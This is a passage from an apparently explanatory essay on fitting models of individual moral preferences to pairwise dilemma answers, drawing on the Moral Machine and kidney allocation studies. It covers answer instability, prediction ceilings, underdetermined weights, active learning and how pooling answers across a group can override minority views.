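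| 55 | Unsteady | Steady | Used many features throughout, with similar weights |
| 153 | Unsteady | Shifting | Used many features throughout, with changing weights |

These differences affected how well people's answers could be predicted. One method fitted a small neural network to 80 percent of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for those who were steady in both. Another method trained a single language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's answers together. Its gap was 5 points, but its error rate was higher than the individual networks' for all four groups, so the smaller gap is no advantage. Some of the gap is to be expected, since people who contradict themselves are bound to be harder to predict. But for the least steady group, the individual networks also tended to get worse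 as the number of questions between training and test grew, which inconsistency alone would not explain.

All the participants in the kidney studies were laypeople with nothing at stake, choosing between hypothetical patients. Doctors or patients might answer more consistently, or be inconsistent for other reasons. The studies also cover only days. Over years people fall ill, have children and change their politics, and a model fitted once would not capture these changes.

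### A ceiling on prediction

Unsteady answers limit how accurate any individual moral model can be. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a dilemma with probability s, and a model predicts that answer with probability q. The prediction matches the person's next answer with probability

q·s + (1 − q)(1 − s) = (1 − s) + q(2s − 1).

Since s is at least one half, this is largest when q = 1, where it equals s. If a person gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time, a model that sees only the dilemma cannot be right more than 86 percent of the time on average, however much data it has and however good its algorithm is. It reaches that limit by always predicting the usual answer. If it instead imitated the person's inconsistency by predicting the usual answer at random 86 percent of the time, it would match only 76 percent of their answers.

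The ceiling for a collection of dilemmas is the average of their s values. If half were easy cases at 99 percent and half were hard ones at 86, the ceiling would be 92.5 percent. The individual models in the kidney studies should be judged against such a ceiling rather than against 100 percent. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, the models predicted 89 percent of answers on average, which may be close to the best possible. The exact ceiling is unknown because most of the pairs appeared only once.

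Even a model that correctly predicts a person's usual answer to every dilemma cannot exceed the ceiling, because it cannot predict when the person will depart from that answer. Repeating a question helps to find the usual answer. If s is 86 percent, a single reply matches the usual answer 86 percent of the time, and the majority of three independent replies matches it 95 percent of the time. If s is 60 percent, three replies raise the chance only to 65 percent, so repetition helps little where people are most uncertain.

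The ceiling applies only to models whose only input is the dilemma. If someone picks the first patient every time in one week and the second patient every time in the next, their stability is 50 percent, but a model that was also given the date could predict every answer.

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues designed already allows for some inconsistency. Its formula assigns a gap of 1.08 between the two outcomes to a person who gives the usual answer 86 percent of the time, and a gap of 2.33 to one who gives it 99 percent of the time. If people change their answers only when the choice is close, the formula describes those changes reasonably well, but if they change them for other reasons, the fitted weights would be misleading.

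### Why people change their answers

A person may give two different answers because one answer was careless. They may be nearly indifferent between the outcomes, so that any small influence can change their answer. They may still be working out what they think, or have reconsidered and changed their mind.

Carelessness probably explains little of the instability in the kidney studies, partly because the researchers excluded sessions in which people failed attention checks. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants also had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. The unstable answers weren't hurried either, since on the three hard pairs people took longer on average when they departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1.

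Near-indifference has better support. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's fitted weights to calculate how far apart that person would rate the two patients. On the hard pairs, people's answers were more stable when the gap was wider (rank correlation 0.54). The calculation is partly circular because the weights were fitted to all the person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. Someone who wavers on a pair will therefore tend to get weights that make it look close. Keswani and colleagues removed this problem by estimating the weights only from the other pairs, and still found that answers were less stable on closer pairs.

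They concluded that instability is not just random noise, because it is associated with difficulty, the number of features a person uses and longer response times. The link with difficulty does not support that conclusion, because random noise of constant size also reverses close decisions more often than clear ones, as the formula of Noothigattu and colleagues predicts.

The 196 people with steady answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been learning what mattered to them, as people often do when they face unfamiliar choices, or they may equally have been tired of reading eight lines about each patient. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations possible and cannot tell from the answers which is right.

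Only a minority of reversals seem to be reasoned changes of mind. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third round. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again, whereas someone who has been persuaded should normally stay persuaded. About 16 percent of participants said they had changed their mind about some dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19 percent of the reversals. People with more open-minded habits of thought were no more likely to reverse themselves. These tests aren't decisive, since people often misreport their own reasoning, but all three provide evidence against deliberation as the main cause. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention tiredness, mood and the influence of other people as possible causes that they did not test.

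### Why the choices rarely settle the matter

Chance variation in a person's answers can look as though they learned something or changed their mind. Suppose someone judges a dilemma ten times and chooses the first patient eight times, with the two exceptions at the beginning. If the exceptions fell at random, both would come at the beginning once in 45 cases. In a study with hundreds of people and six repeated dilemmas, several such sequences would occur by chance. Data with only one answer to each dilemma, as on the Moral Machine, can't show whether a person's answers changed over time.

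A choice also doesn't show how strong the preference was. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that inferring preferences from inconsistent choices requires an assumption about how the noise is distributed. For example, a person might rate the first patient 1 point higher on six days out of ten and the second patient 3 points higher on the other four. This person would choose the first patient more often but, on average, rate the second 0.6 points higher. The formula for fitting moral weights can't represent such a person because it assumes that the noise is symmetrical.

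Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can remove the need for that assumption. They draw on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates evidence for two options until one side reaches a threshold. The stronger the preference, the sooner this happens. In the example, the person would choose the second patient quickly and the first slowly, which would reveal that the less frequent choice reflected the stronger preference.

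Several methods now use response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds them to models fitted to pairwise choices, so that the models need fewer questions, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses them to learn how strong each preference is. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the idea beyond the drift-diffusion model and notes that even experiments not designed to study response times usually have the necessary time stamps. But a person may also be slow because of an interruption. In the second kidney study, response times to the hard pairs had a standard deviation of 8 to 10 seconds, while the average times for usual and unusual answers differed by only 1 to 5 seconds. A single response time is therefore very weak evidence about an answer, and a typical Moral Machine visitor gave only about 14 answers.

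Near-indifference can produce stable answers as well as unstable ones. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes two kidney patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When participants had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most tossed a coin when that was an option. A model fitted to the forced choices would assign a large weight to a difference that most participants considered too small to decide the matter.

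McElfresh and colleagues tested the effect of offering a coin flip on 15 kidney questions. Among 60 people who had to choose a patient, 83 percent of answers went to the more popular patient in each pair. Another 62 people could also flip a coin, and did so for 30 percent of their answers. If people who would flip the coin choose at random when forced to pick, splitting the second group's flips evenly between the two patients should have reproduced the 83 percent, but it gave 77 percent.

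Some people also choose to flip a coin for reasons other than the patients seeming equal. In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues compared several explanations for each of 106 people who chose the coin flip at least once. For 29 of them, the best-fitting rule was based on the patients being nearly equal. For 22, it was that they refused to choose when both patients had a strong claim. Someone who follows this second rule is not indifferent and may think it wrong to decide.

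### Which answer to honour

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, a combination of both, or neither. The answer depends on why the preference changed.

If one of the answers was a slip, it makes sense to use the answer the person usually gives, since neither the first nor the latest deserves special weight. If the person is nearly indifferent, the system should record something close to a tie. Boerstler and colleagues add that the patients do care who gets the kidney, so even a tie must be broken in a defensible way.

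When a person answers the same dilemma differently over time, their latest answers are the best guide if they were still forming their view, but their earliest are better if they were getting tired. Both explanations produce the same record of choices, so the choices alone don't show which answers to rely on.

A real change of mind is also a reason to use the latest answer, and it makes averaging a particularly poor choice. A person might first think that past crimes should count heavily against a patient and later decide that they should not count at all. A model fitted to all their answers would give crimes moderate weight, a position the person rejected both times.

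Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give a reason to honour neither answer. Two incompatible judgments about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct, and they argue that without an independent way to tell which is right, a person has no good reason to trust either. The argument is strongest against using such judgments as evidence about morality. But a voting system may be meant only to represent what people think. Somebody who gives one answer 86 percent of the time leans that way, whether or not they are right, while somebody at 50 percent has no leaning to represent.

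How much stability is enough depends partly on the stakes. Boerstler and colleagues consider 80 to 90 percent stability adequate for minor decisions, but they argue that nobody should base kidney policy on a study that did not test whether answers change over time. That seems right as a standard for research. It is a weaker argument for leaving such decisions to a person, since a doctor who decides each case once may be no more consistent, and any inconsistency would go unnoticed.

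The most direct remedy is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. This takes time and may not produce a final answer, since people also revise their reasons when researchers interview them.

### Correcting for noise or drift

Most technical remedies assume a single cause for changed answers. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, treat them as mistakes. They assume that every respondent has a true preference and that a fixed proportion ε of the recorded answers, less than half, are flipped at random. They developed their method for training language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, but the idea applies to any pairwise comparison.

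Ordinary fitting penalises a model according to how improbable it considered the recorded answer. If ℓ is that penalty, Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

[(1 − ε)·ℓ(recorded answer) − ε·ℓ(opposite answer)] / (1 − 2ε).

This equals the penalty for the true answer when averaged over the random flips, so the noise no longer biases the fit, but it still makes the estimates less precise. The bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.39 when ε is 14 percent, and offsetting that requires nearly twice as many answers.

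A single flip rate fits the kidney data badly. If 14 percent of all answers were random flips, no dilemma could have an average stability much above 86 percent, but the easy pairs reached 99 percent. The method also assumes that each person has a true answer beneath the noise, and someone who is nearly indifferent may not have one.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) treats changed answers as real changes in preference. Its method, also designed for language models, gives the most recent answers full weight and multiplies the weight by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. With γ = 0.8, an answer five steps old counts about a third as much as the latest. The method requires some limit on how far preferences can move in total, and it treats present preferences as the ones that matter. In tests with simulated drift, it did better than methods that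 ignore time, and it did no worse when there was no drift. Those tests were designed so that the later preferences were the right target, but a tired respondent's later answers may be worse than their earlier ones.

Discounting also reduces the information in a person's answers. If a designer applied γ = 0.8 to each successive answer from a person who gave 14, the weighted answers would be about as informative as eight equally weighted ones.

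## What thirteen answers reveal about one person

In one session on the Moral Machine, a visitor judges 13 dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues fit 23 moral weights to each person's answers. Even if the visitor thinks carefully and would answer the same way on any other day, infinitely many sets of weights are compatible with those 13 answers, including some that lead to opposite decisions in the next dilemma.

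### More weights than answers

For each dilemma j, the difference vector dⱼ is the features of the first outcome minus those of the second, and sⱼ is +1 if the person chose the first outcome and −1 if they chose the second. Weights β are consistent with answer j when sⱼ(β·dⱼ) is positive. Each answer adds log Φ(sⱼ(β·dⱼ)) to the log-likelihood L(β), which the fit maximises.

If none of the 13 difference vectors is a weighted sum of the others, they are linearly independent. The 13 equations β·dⱼ = sⱼ, which have 23 unknowns, then cannot contradict one another, so they always have a solution β*. Every sⱼ(β*·dⱼ) equals 1, so β* agrees with all 13 answers. This holds for each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns of answers, so some set of moral weights would fit a visitor's answers even if the visitor chose every one by tossing a coin.

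If we multiply β* by a number c, the log-likelihood becomes 13 log Φ(c), which rises towards zero as c grows but never reaches it. No finite β gives a log-likelihood of zero, so the likelihood has no maximum. The same happens in logistic regression, a closely related model. As *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes, Albert and Anderson showed in 1984 that that model's likelihood has a finite maximum only if no set of weights separates the two kinds of answer perfectly.

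The thirteen answers don't determine the proportions between the weights either. Thirteen equations leave ten independent directions in which the weights can move without changing any β·dⱼ, or more if the difference vectors are not independent. One of these directions changes no predictions, because the 23rd feature, the total number of characters, is the sum of the 20 character counts. Adding 5 to its weight and subtracting 5 from the weight of every character therefore has no effect, and the model effectively has 22 weights. Moving the weights in the other nine or more directions does change predictions for other dilemmas.

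A second session helps less than one might expect. In 1965 the engineer Thomas Cover calculated how many patterns of answers a weighted sum can reproduce when the questions bear no special relation to one another. With 22 weights, it can reproduce 99.99 percent of the possible patterns for 26 answers, 79 percent for 39 and 13 percent for 52. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would therefore have to play three or four full sessions before the model had much chance of failing to fit their answers. Someone with consistent priorities is easier to fit perfectly, and would need to answer even more questions before the maximum became finite.

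In very large problems the change is abrupt. Candès and Sur proved that in logistic regression with normally distributed features, a finite maximum likelihood estimate almost never exists above a certain ratio of features to answers (*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, 2018). *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extended the result to a wide range of models with two possible answers.

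### Two answers and three features

A smaller case shows what this means for a decision. The features are the number of deaths, the number of children among the dead, and whether the victims were crossing legally (1 if so, 0 if not). In the first of two dilemmas, a respondent would rather kill one adult than three, all crossing legally. In the second, they would rather kill two adults crossing illegally than two children crossing legally. Subtracting the rejected outcome from the chosen one gives (−2, 0, 0) for the first dilemma and (0, −2, −1) for the second.

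The second answer may come from concern for children or from respect for the law. Model A is based on the first motive and model B on the second. The new dilemma is between killing a child who crosses illegally and killing an adult who crosses legally.

| | Weights on deaths, children, legal crossing | Gap in first dilemma | Gap in second dilemma | Prediction for the new dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
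| Model A | −1, −1, 0 | 2 | 2 | Kill the adult (84%) |
| Model B | −1, 0, −2 | 2 | 2 | Kill the child (98%) |

Both models give the respondent's pair of answers a probability of 95.5 percent, so we cannot use the answers to choose between them. Halving all the weights lowers that probability to 71 percent, and doubling them raises it to 99.99 percent. Maximising the likelihood therefore means increasing the weights without limit in both models, which still fit the answers equally well.

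### What a penalty adds to the answers

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for large weights and maximise

L(β) − λ·|β|²,

where |β|² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a positive number that the designer picks. This expression has exactly one maximum, and it is finite. Another remedy is to start with all weights at zero, improve them in small steps and stop after a while.

Either way, the fitted weights are a combination of the difference vectors of the questions asked. A feature that never differed between the two outcomes gets a weight of exactly zero. In the small example, the second difference vector is (0, −2, −1), so a penalised model gives children twice the weight of legal crossing. It does so only because the dilemma happened to contain two children. The model then predicts that the respondent would kill the adult in the new dilemma.

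Suppose the designer had recorded legal crossing as +1 and illegal crossing as −1, instead of 1 and 0. The second difference vector becomes (0, −2, −2), and the two weights become equal. In the new dilemma, the outcomes differ by two units of legality and only one child, so the model predicts that the respondent would kill the child. The recoding has reversed the prediction even though the respondent's answers are the same. It would make no difference to a fit with enough answers and no penalty.

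The redundant feature in the Moral Machine model, the total number of characters, would matter in the same way. Without the total, giving all 20 character types the same weight w adds 20w² to the sum of squared weights. With it, the model can put most of that weight on a single feature, which adds only about 0.95w². Including the total would therefore push a penalised model towards counting characters and away from distinguishing between them.

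The penalty also affects each voter's influence on the summary model, which grows with the size of the voter's weights. When the answers can be fitted perfectly, using a smaller λ or stopping training later produces larger weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues describe plain maximum likelihood and mention neither a penalty nor a stopping rule. Most of their voters gave too few answers for a finite maximum, so some setting in the software must have kept the weights finite. They do not report which setting, a serious gap because the setting helps determine these voters' models.

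### The simulated learning curve

To test the learning step, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The main test had 20 voters, each with weights on ten features. Each voter compared random pairs of outcomes, with the same random noise as in the formula, and the program fitted a model to each voter's answers. The researchers then generated sets of five outcomes and held two Borda counts on each set, one with the true models and one with the fitted models. They recorded how often the winners matched, over 100 sets and 50 repetitions, and then varied the settings one at a time.

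| Setting | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| Main test (20 voters, 10 features, 5 outcomes) | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 outcomes | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures measure whether the program finds the group's winner, not how accurately it predicts one person's choices. In the row for 40 voters, each voter still answers 30 questions, so the individual models are no better than before, but the score rises by 5 points because more of their errors offset one another.

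The last row is closest to the Moral Machine, but each voter in it still has more than twice as many answers as the average visitor and slightly fewer weights to estimate. The invented voters also follow a weighted sum exactly, which real people may not.

A rough calculation suggests that a model could use 13 answers to predict just under 70 percent of a person's choices, where guessing would get 50 percent. The calculation assumes that the person follows 22 weights without any randomness, that the designers know nothing about the person in advance, and that dilemmas vary equally in every direction. Even if each answer revealed exactly how much the person preferred one outcome to the other, the best estimate of β would typically point about 40 degrees away from the true weights. Two sets of weights at that angle disagree on 40/180 of all dilemmas, so the model would be right 78 percent of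 the time. It would do worse in practice because real answers reveal only which outcome the person prefers.

Noothigattu and colleagues concede that about 14 comparisons per voter "may not be sufficient for learning truly accurate voter models". They point to pooling as one remedy, and to the food donation project, where many people answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted their answers with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Peters later used the same data in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024). They write that individual models built on 13 comparisons have low accuracy, and they train one model per country instead.

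### Choosing the next question

Random dilemmas are an inefficient way to learn about one person. If somebody has already chosen to spare three people rather than one, asking about five against one will probably reveal nothing. Active learning uses the answers so far to choose each new question to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

Suppose the only unknown is how many extra deaths among people crossing illegally a respondent would accept to spare one person crossing legally, and that this number lies between 0 and 8. A question that sets the trade-off at 4 halves the range whatever the answer. Two more questions, each at the middle of the remaining range, narrow it to a width of 1. Three questions at random points would leave an average width of 3.2. The advantage of choosing midpoints grows quickly with more questions, because each one halves the range while random questions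 increasingly fall outside it.

With many features there is no single range to halve, so the program compares the predictions of all the weights that remain plausible. A common method, Bayesian active learning by disagreement, scores each question by

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even chance. Take models A and B from the example above and treat them as equally likely. In the new dilemma, A gives a 16 percent chance that the respondent would kill the child and B gives 98 percent. The average is 57 percent, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.63 and 0.16 bits, or 0.39 on average, so the question is worth about 0.59 bits. Repeating the second dilemma is worth nothing, because both models make the same prediction. A dilemma that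 both models regard as a toss-up is also worth nothing, since the reply would be pure chance.

The program therefore asks about the child and the adult. If the respondent would kill the adult, the probability of model A, which was still 50 percent after the first two questions, rises to 0.841/(0.841 + 0.023), or 97 percent.

Thirteen answers with two options each can distinguish at most 8,192 kinds of person. Learning just whether each of 22 weights is positive or negative requires distinguishing about 4.2 million. Unless designers know something about people in advance, even perfect questions would leave most of the model undetermined after one session.

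### Chosen questions with real people

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested active learning on priorities for scarce hospital beds. They recruited paid online workers and analysed the answers of 193. Participants compared policies for giving critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers had simulated 25 policies with British data and described each by 16 features, such as the life-years saved and the chances of survival in six age groups.

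Each participant answered ten questions that the program chose and ten random ones. The order of the two sets varied between participants, with unrelated puzzles in between. The program kept track of all the weights compatible with a person's answers, allowing for a limited total amount of inconsistency. It chose each question to make the policy it could recommend as good as possible in the worst case, with the least helpful reply and the least favourable remaining weights. At the end it recommended one policy based on the chosen questions and another based on the random ones, and participants said which they preferred.

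Of the 155 people who preferred one of the two policies, 94 picked the one from the chosen questions and 61 the one from the random questions. Johnston and colleagues call this a 21 percent advantage, which is the difference of 33 people divided by 155. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, since about two in five of these people preferred the policy from the random questions.

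Ten answers are too few to determine 16 weights, just as 13 are too few to determine 23. The method can still work because it only has to find a good policy in a list of 25, and many different sets of weights favour the same policy. Designers of a self-driving car don't have such a list because they don't know which dilemma the car will face.

Learning the weights themselves takes more questions. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 people from academic communities what a heart transplant system should achieve, with only six features to weigh. In simulations, random questions had not reached the target precision after 250 attempts. With deliberately chosen questions, it took about 40 per person, with a range from 17 to 74.

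The fitted weights then predicted 75.8 percent of each person's answers to ten new random questions. In most of the errors, the two options scored within 0.1 of each other, and the figure rose to 91.2 percent when Zilberstein and colleagues forgave these errors. Thirteen participants had also explained their choices in writing, but language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79.2 percent of their answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3 percent.

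The study left out people who gave up, which they did after about eight questions on average, so these results come from unusually patient people. A public website that asked 40 questions would presumably also lose many visitors, and those who stayed might not share the views of those who left.

### When chosen questions lose their advantage

Active learning chooses each question using the earlier answers and an assumed form of the model, so it can go wrong when either is misleading. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) examined this with simulated respondents in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. They compared random questions with the Bayesian method and with a simpler method that always picks the pair whose scores are closest under the current model. Each simulated respondent answered up to 50 questions, and the fitted weights were then tested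 on 1,000 new comparisons. When respondents had fixed linear preferences and answered without noise, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

When noise affected only the answers, so that close calls could go either way, the Bayesian method kept its lead even at high levels of noise, while the simpler method did about as well as random questions. When the weights varied from one question to the next, neither method had much advantage unless the variation was small.

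A lasting change of preference could make active learning worse than random questions. In one simulation, respondents with ten features began using only the feature they had cared about most after 20 or 30 questions. For the rest of the session, both active methods were no more accurate than random questions, and sometimes less accurate, because they had chosen their earlier questions to measure preferences that respondents no longer had. With five features and an early switch, the Bayesian method was ahead again within ten questions. The scenario is realistic, since many participants in the kidney studies also came to rely on fewer features, though over several days.

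When the model was wrong, choosing questions usually lost its advantage over asking random ones but did not do worse. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who follow if-then rules, weigh some features only in combination, or use information missing from the data. The further these people's judgments were from a simple weighted sum, the less choosing questions helped. With if-then rules and few features, both methods of choosing questions did about as well as random questions or slightly worse.

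In a single session on a website, a late change of mind is a small risk, and a wrong model seems a greater one. For example, the Moral Machine model has no weight for whether the car swerves, so a program that used it to choose questions would not choose any to test whether swerving matters to the person.

The most efficient questions can also be the most sensitive to wrong answers. When simulated answers were noisy, a method by Zilberstein and colleagues had 30 percent less error than an existing one that needed about as few questions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) describes a method by Bertsimas and O'Hair that explicitly allows for a limited number of wrong answers among those already given.

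Researchers could also let people say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated respondents who are sometimes undecided, either because strong considerations conflict or because none apply. When these respondents had to choose and did so in ways the learner did not expect, such as by following a fixed order of priorities, some measures of accuracy fell sharply and others only a little. The learner needed considerably fewer questions when respondents could report their indecision, because a forced choice hides the fact that the outcomes are close or in conflict.

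Because the Moral Machine varied its dilemmas at random, the researchers could estimate the average effect of age or lawfulness on people's choices without assuming any formula for how a person combines these factors. Those averages would have been much harder to interpret if each visitor's questions had been tailored to their earlier answers.

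## Filling the gaps with other people's answers

A visitor's 13 answers leave many moral weights uncertain, but other visitors' answers show which values are common. If nearly everyone spares children, a new visitor who has never judged a dilemma with a child in it would probably spare them too. A program that pools answers starts with the values typical of a group and adjusts them to fit each person's own answers. This makes predictions more accurate on average, but part of what the system records as one person's values then comes from other people.

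### Drawing each person's weights from a group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied pooling to the Moral Machine in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. They first reduced the number of things to learn. They described each outcome with 24 numbers, which cover the 20 character types and circumstances such as the crossing signal, then used a table of zeros and ones to convert these into 18 more abstract features. For example, a female doctor adds one to both the "female" count and the "doctor" count, so an answer about a male doctor is also evidence about her.

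The features describe who survives, so most weights are positive. If x₁ lists the features of swerving and x₀ those of staying on course, a person with weights β swerves with probability

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x₁ − x₀))).

This curve has almost the same shape as the one Noothigattu and colleagues use. What is new is the assumption that the weights of person i come from a normal distribution shared by the whole group:

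βᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ).

Here μ lists the group's average weights. The covariance matrix Σ records how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that values infants highly to value pregnancy highly too. If the data support this, a person's answer about infants also shifts the estimate of their weight for pregnancy, even if none of their dilemmas included a pregnant woman.

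The program estimates all these unknowns together, using Bayes' rule:

P(all β, μ, Σ | answers) ∝ P(answers | all β) · P(all β | μ, Σ) · P(μ) · P(Σ).

P(answers | all β) is higher when the weights fit each person's answers, and P(all β | μ, Σ) is higher when the weights are plausible for a member of the group. P(μ) and P(Σ) express the starting assumptions that the averages lie around zero and that most weights are only loosely related. Modelling the group adds 189 unknowns (18 averages, 18 variances and 153 covariances), but every member's answers help to estimate them.

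### A test with eight answers per person

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 visitors who had finished at least one session. They drew samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They did the same with three simpler models.

| Model | Weights | Described by | Effect of adding more people |
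|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | The same for everyone | Characters | Accuracy improves |
| Benchmark 2 | The same for everyone | Abstract features | Accuracy improves |
| Benchmark 3 | Separate for each person, with no group | Abstract features | No improvement |
| Hierarchical model | Separate for each person, drawn from a group | Abstract features | Accuracy improves |

Benchmark 3 cannot improve as more people join the sample, because each person still has only eight answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's margin over benchmark 2 to what it learns about individuals, and its margin over benchmark 3 to what it learns from the group. They plot the accuracies but do not give the numbers.

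*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) describes a simple choice model fitted to Moral Machine answers. The researchers looked for dilemmas where a neural network predicted answers better, then added features for those dilemmas, such as whether the choice was between humans and animals. The improved model used the same weights for everybody and predicted 77.1 percent of answers correctly, almost as many as the network. So a model with no information about who is answering probably can't do much better than 77 percent.

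A model built only from one person's 13 answers gets just under 70 percent right, by the rough calculation for a single session. The two figures refer to different mixes of dilemmas, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a model that ignores who is answering may well predict a visitor's choices better than one built from that visitor's answers alone.

Kim and colleagues also examined response times for 22,451 answers from 1,727 American visitors. People took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction of their choice was less certain. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes hard dilemmas from easy ones. But a dilemma that is hard for one visitor is likely to be hard for most, so the pattern could appear even if the weights estimated for each person were poor.

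### One weight, worked through

Suppose one weight measures how much a person favours the young over the elderly. It averages 1.0 across the group, with a standard deviation of 0.5. One visitor's own answers suggest a weight of −0.5, a preference for sparing the elderly. Because the visitor gave so few answers, this estimate has a standard error of 1.0.

If the errors and the group both follow a bell curve, the pooled estimate is an average of the two figures, in which each counts in proportion to its precision (one divided by its variance):

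(−0.5/1.0² + 1.0/0.5²) / (1/1.0² + 1/0.5²) = (−0.5 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 0.7.

The visitor's answers count for 20 percent and the group average for 80 percent. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. The visitor's answers favoured the elderly, but the model predicts that this person will side with the group and spare the young. If each session had a standard error of 1.0 and the answers kept pointing to −0.5, the pooled estimate would turn negative only after more than eight sessions in total.

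The change also affects the estimates of related weights. Suppose the weight on pregnancy has the same average and spread as the weight on youth, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The answers lowered the estimate for youth by 0.3, from 1.0 to 0.7, so the estimate for pregnancy falls by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, to 0.76.

Overruling the visitor like this is usually correct. Under the same assumptions, only 2.3 percent of the group really favour the elderly, but about 19 percent get a negative estimate from their own answers. About 93 percent of those people actually favour the young, and their estimates are negative because of chance error, either from the dilemmas they were shown or from inconsistency in their answers. Pooling reduces the average squared error of the estimates from 1.0 to 0.2.

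### What happens to a minority

These figures depend on the weights following a bell curve, but moral opinion may divide into camps. Suppose 90 percent of the group have a weight of 1.17 and the other 10 percent have a weight of −0.5. The average is still 1.0 and the standard deviation is still 0.5, so a program based on a bell curve would pool everyone's estimates exactly as before.

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Everyone |
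|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, own answers only | 88% | 69% | 86% |
| Correct direction, pooled | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 90% |
| Average squared error, own answers only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average squared error, pooled | 0.06 | 1.48 | 0.20 |

By either measure, pooling improves the result for the group as a whole, but it makes the result much worse for the minority. A pooled estimate is negative only if the person's own estimate is below −4, which happens to about two in 10,000 members of the minority. Kim and colleagues report accuracy averaged over everyone, so their test could not reveal such a loss. Detecting it would require separate scores for people who disagree with the group, and identifying those people reliably takes many more than 13 answers each.

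A program that allowed for two camps would treat dissenters much better, though its designers would first have to discover that the camps exist. It would start with a 10 percent chance that our visitor belongs to the minority, and the estimate of −0.5 would raise this to 31 percent. The minority would become the more likely camp with about 1.6 times as much evidence pointing the same way. That would take 21 answers, compared with more than 104 with the bell curve.

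Statisticians have long known about this trade-off. In the 1950s, Charles Stein discovered that when estimating three or more quantities at once, a method that combines them can have a lower total error on average than separate estimates, even if the quantities are unrelated. Individual estimates can still get worse. Efron and Morris therefore proposed limiting how far the method may move any single estimate, and showed that this gives up only a small part of the total gain. To preserve our visitor's preference, the limit would have to be below 0.5.

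If the bell curve is right, 0.7 is a good prediction of what the visitor would choose. It is much less suitable as the visitor's vote, because four fifths of it comes from the group. An official who filled in absent citizens' ballots based on how their neighbours voted would often be right, but nobody would accept those ballots as the citizens' own.

Whether pooling affects the decision depends on how the system combines the individual models. If it averages them into a summary model and everyone's estimates are equally precise, the average weights stay the same, because pooling lowers estimates above the group average and raises those below it by amounts that cancel out. If the individual models vote separately, as in the food donation project, pooling can remove the minority from the count. A group split 90 to 10 on sparing the young over the elderly would then appear almost unanimous.

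### Countries in place of people

Chandak and colleagues pooled answers completely within each country. To test voting rules that give groups a proportionate share of decisions, they replaced the inaccurate individual models with one model for each of the 197 countries with more than 100 recorded answers, and treated each country as a voter. Everyone in a country shares the same model, so a person's own answers matter only through their small effect on it.

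More answers per model reduce chance error, but the method discards all disagreement within countries. If 60 percent of a country's visitors would spare the passengers and 40 percent the pedestrians, the country casts a single vote, probably for the passengers. Two countries with the same internal split appear to agree completely. When Chandak and colleagues generated alternatives at random, the country models had very similar preferences, and the researchers had to pick alternatives that produced more disagreement.

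Some of these voters are also based on very few answers. Eight visitors who each play one session provide 104 answers, which is enough for their country to qualify, and its vote then counts as much as that of the United States.

Chandak and colleagues support grouping by country by citing Kim and colleagues as having found that it improves accuracy. But Kim and colleagues' prediction test put random visitors into a group and did not compare countries with any other grouping. The test is therefore not evidence that national cultures are informative, though correlations reported by Awad and colleagues suggest they may well be.

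### Language models given a person's past answers

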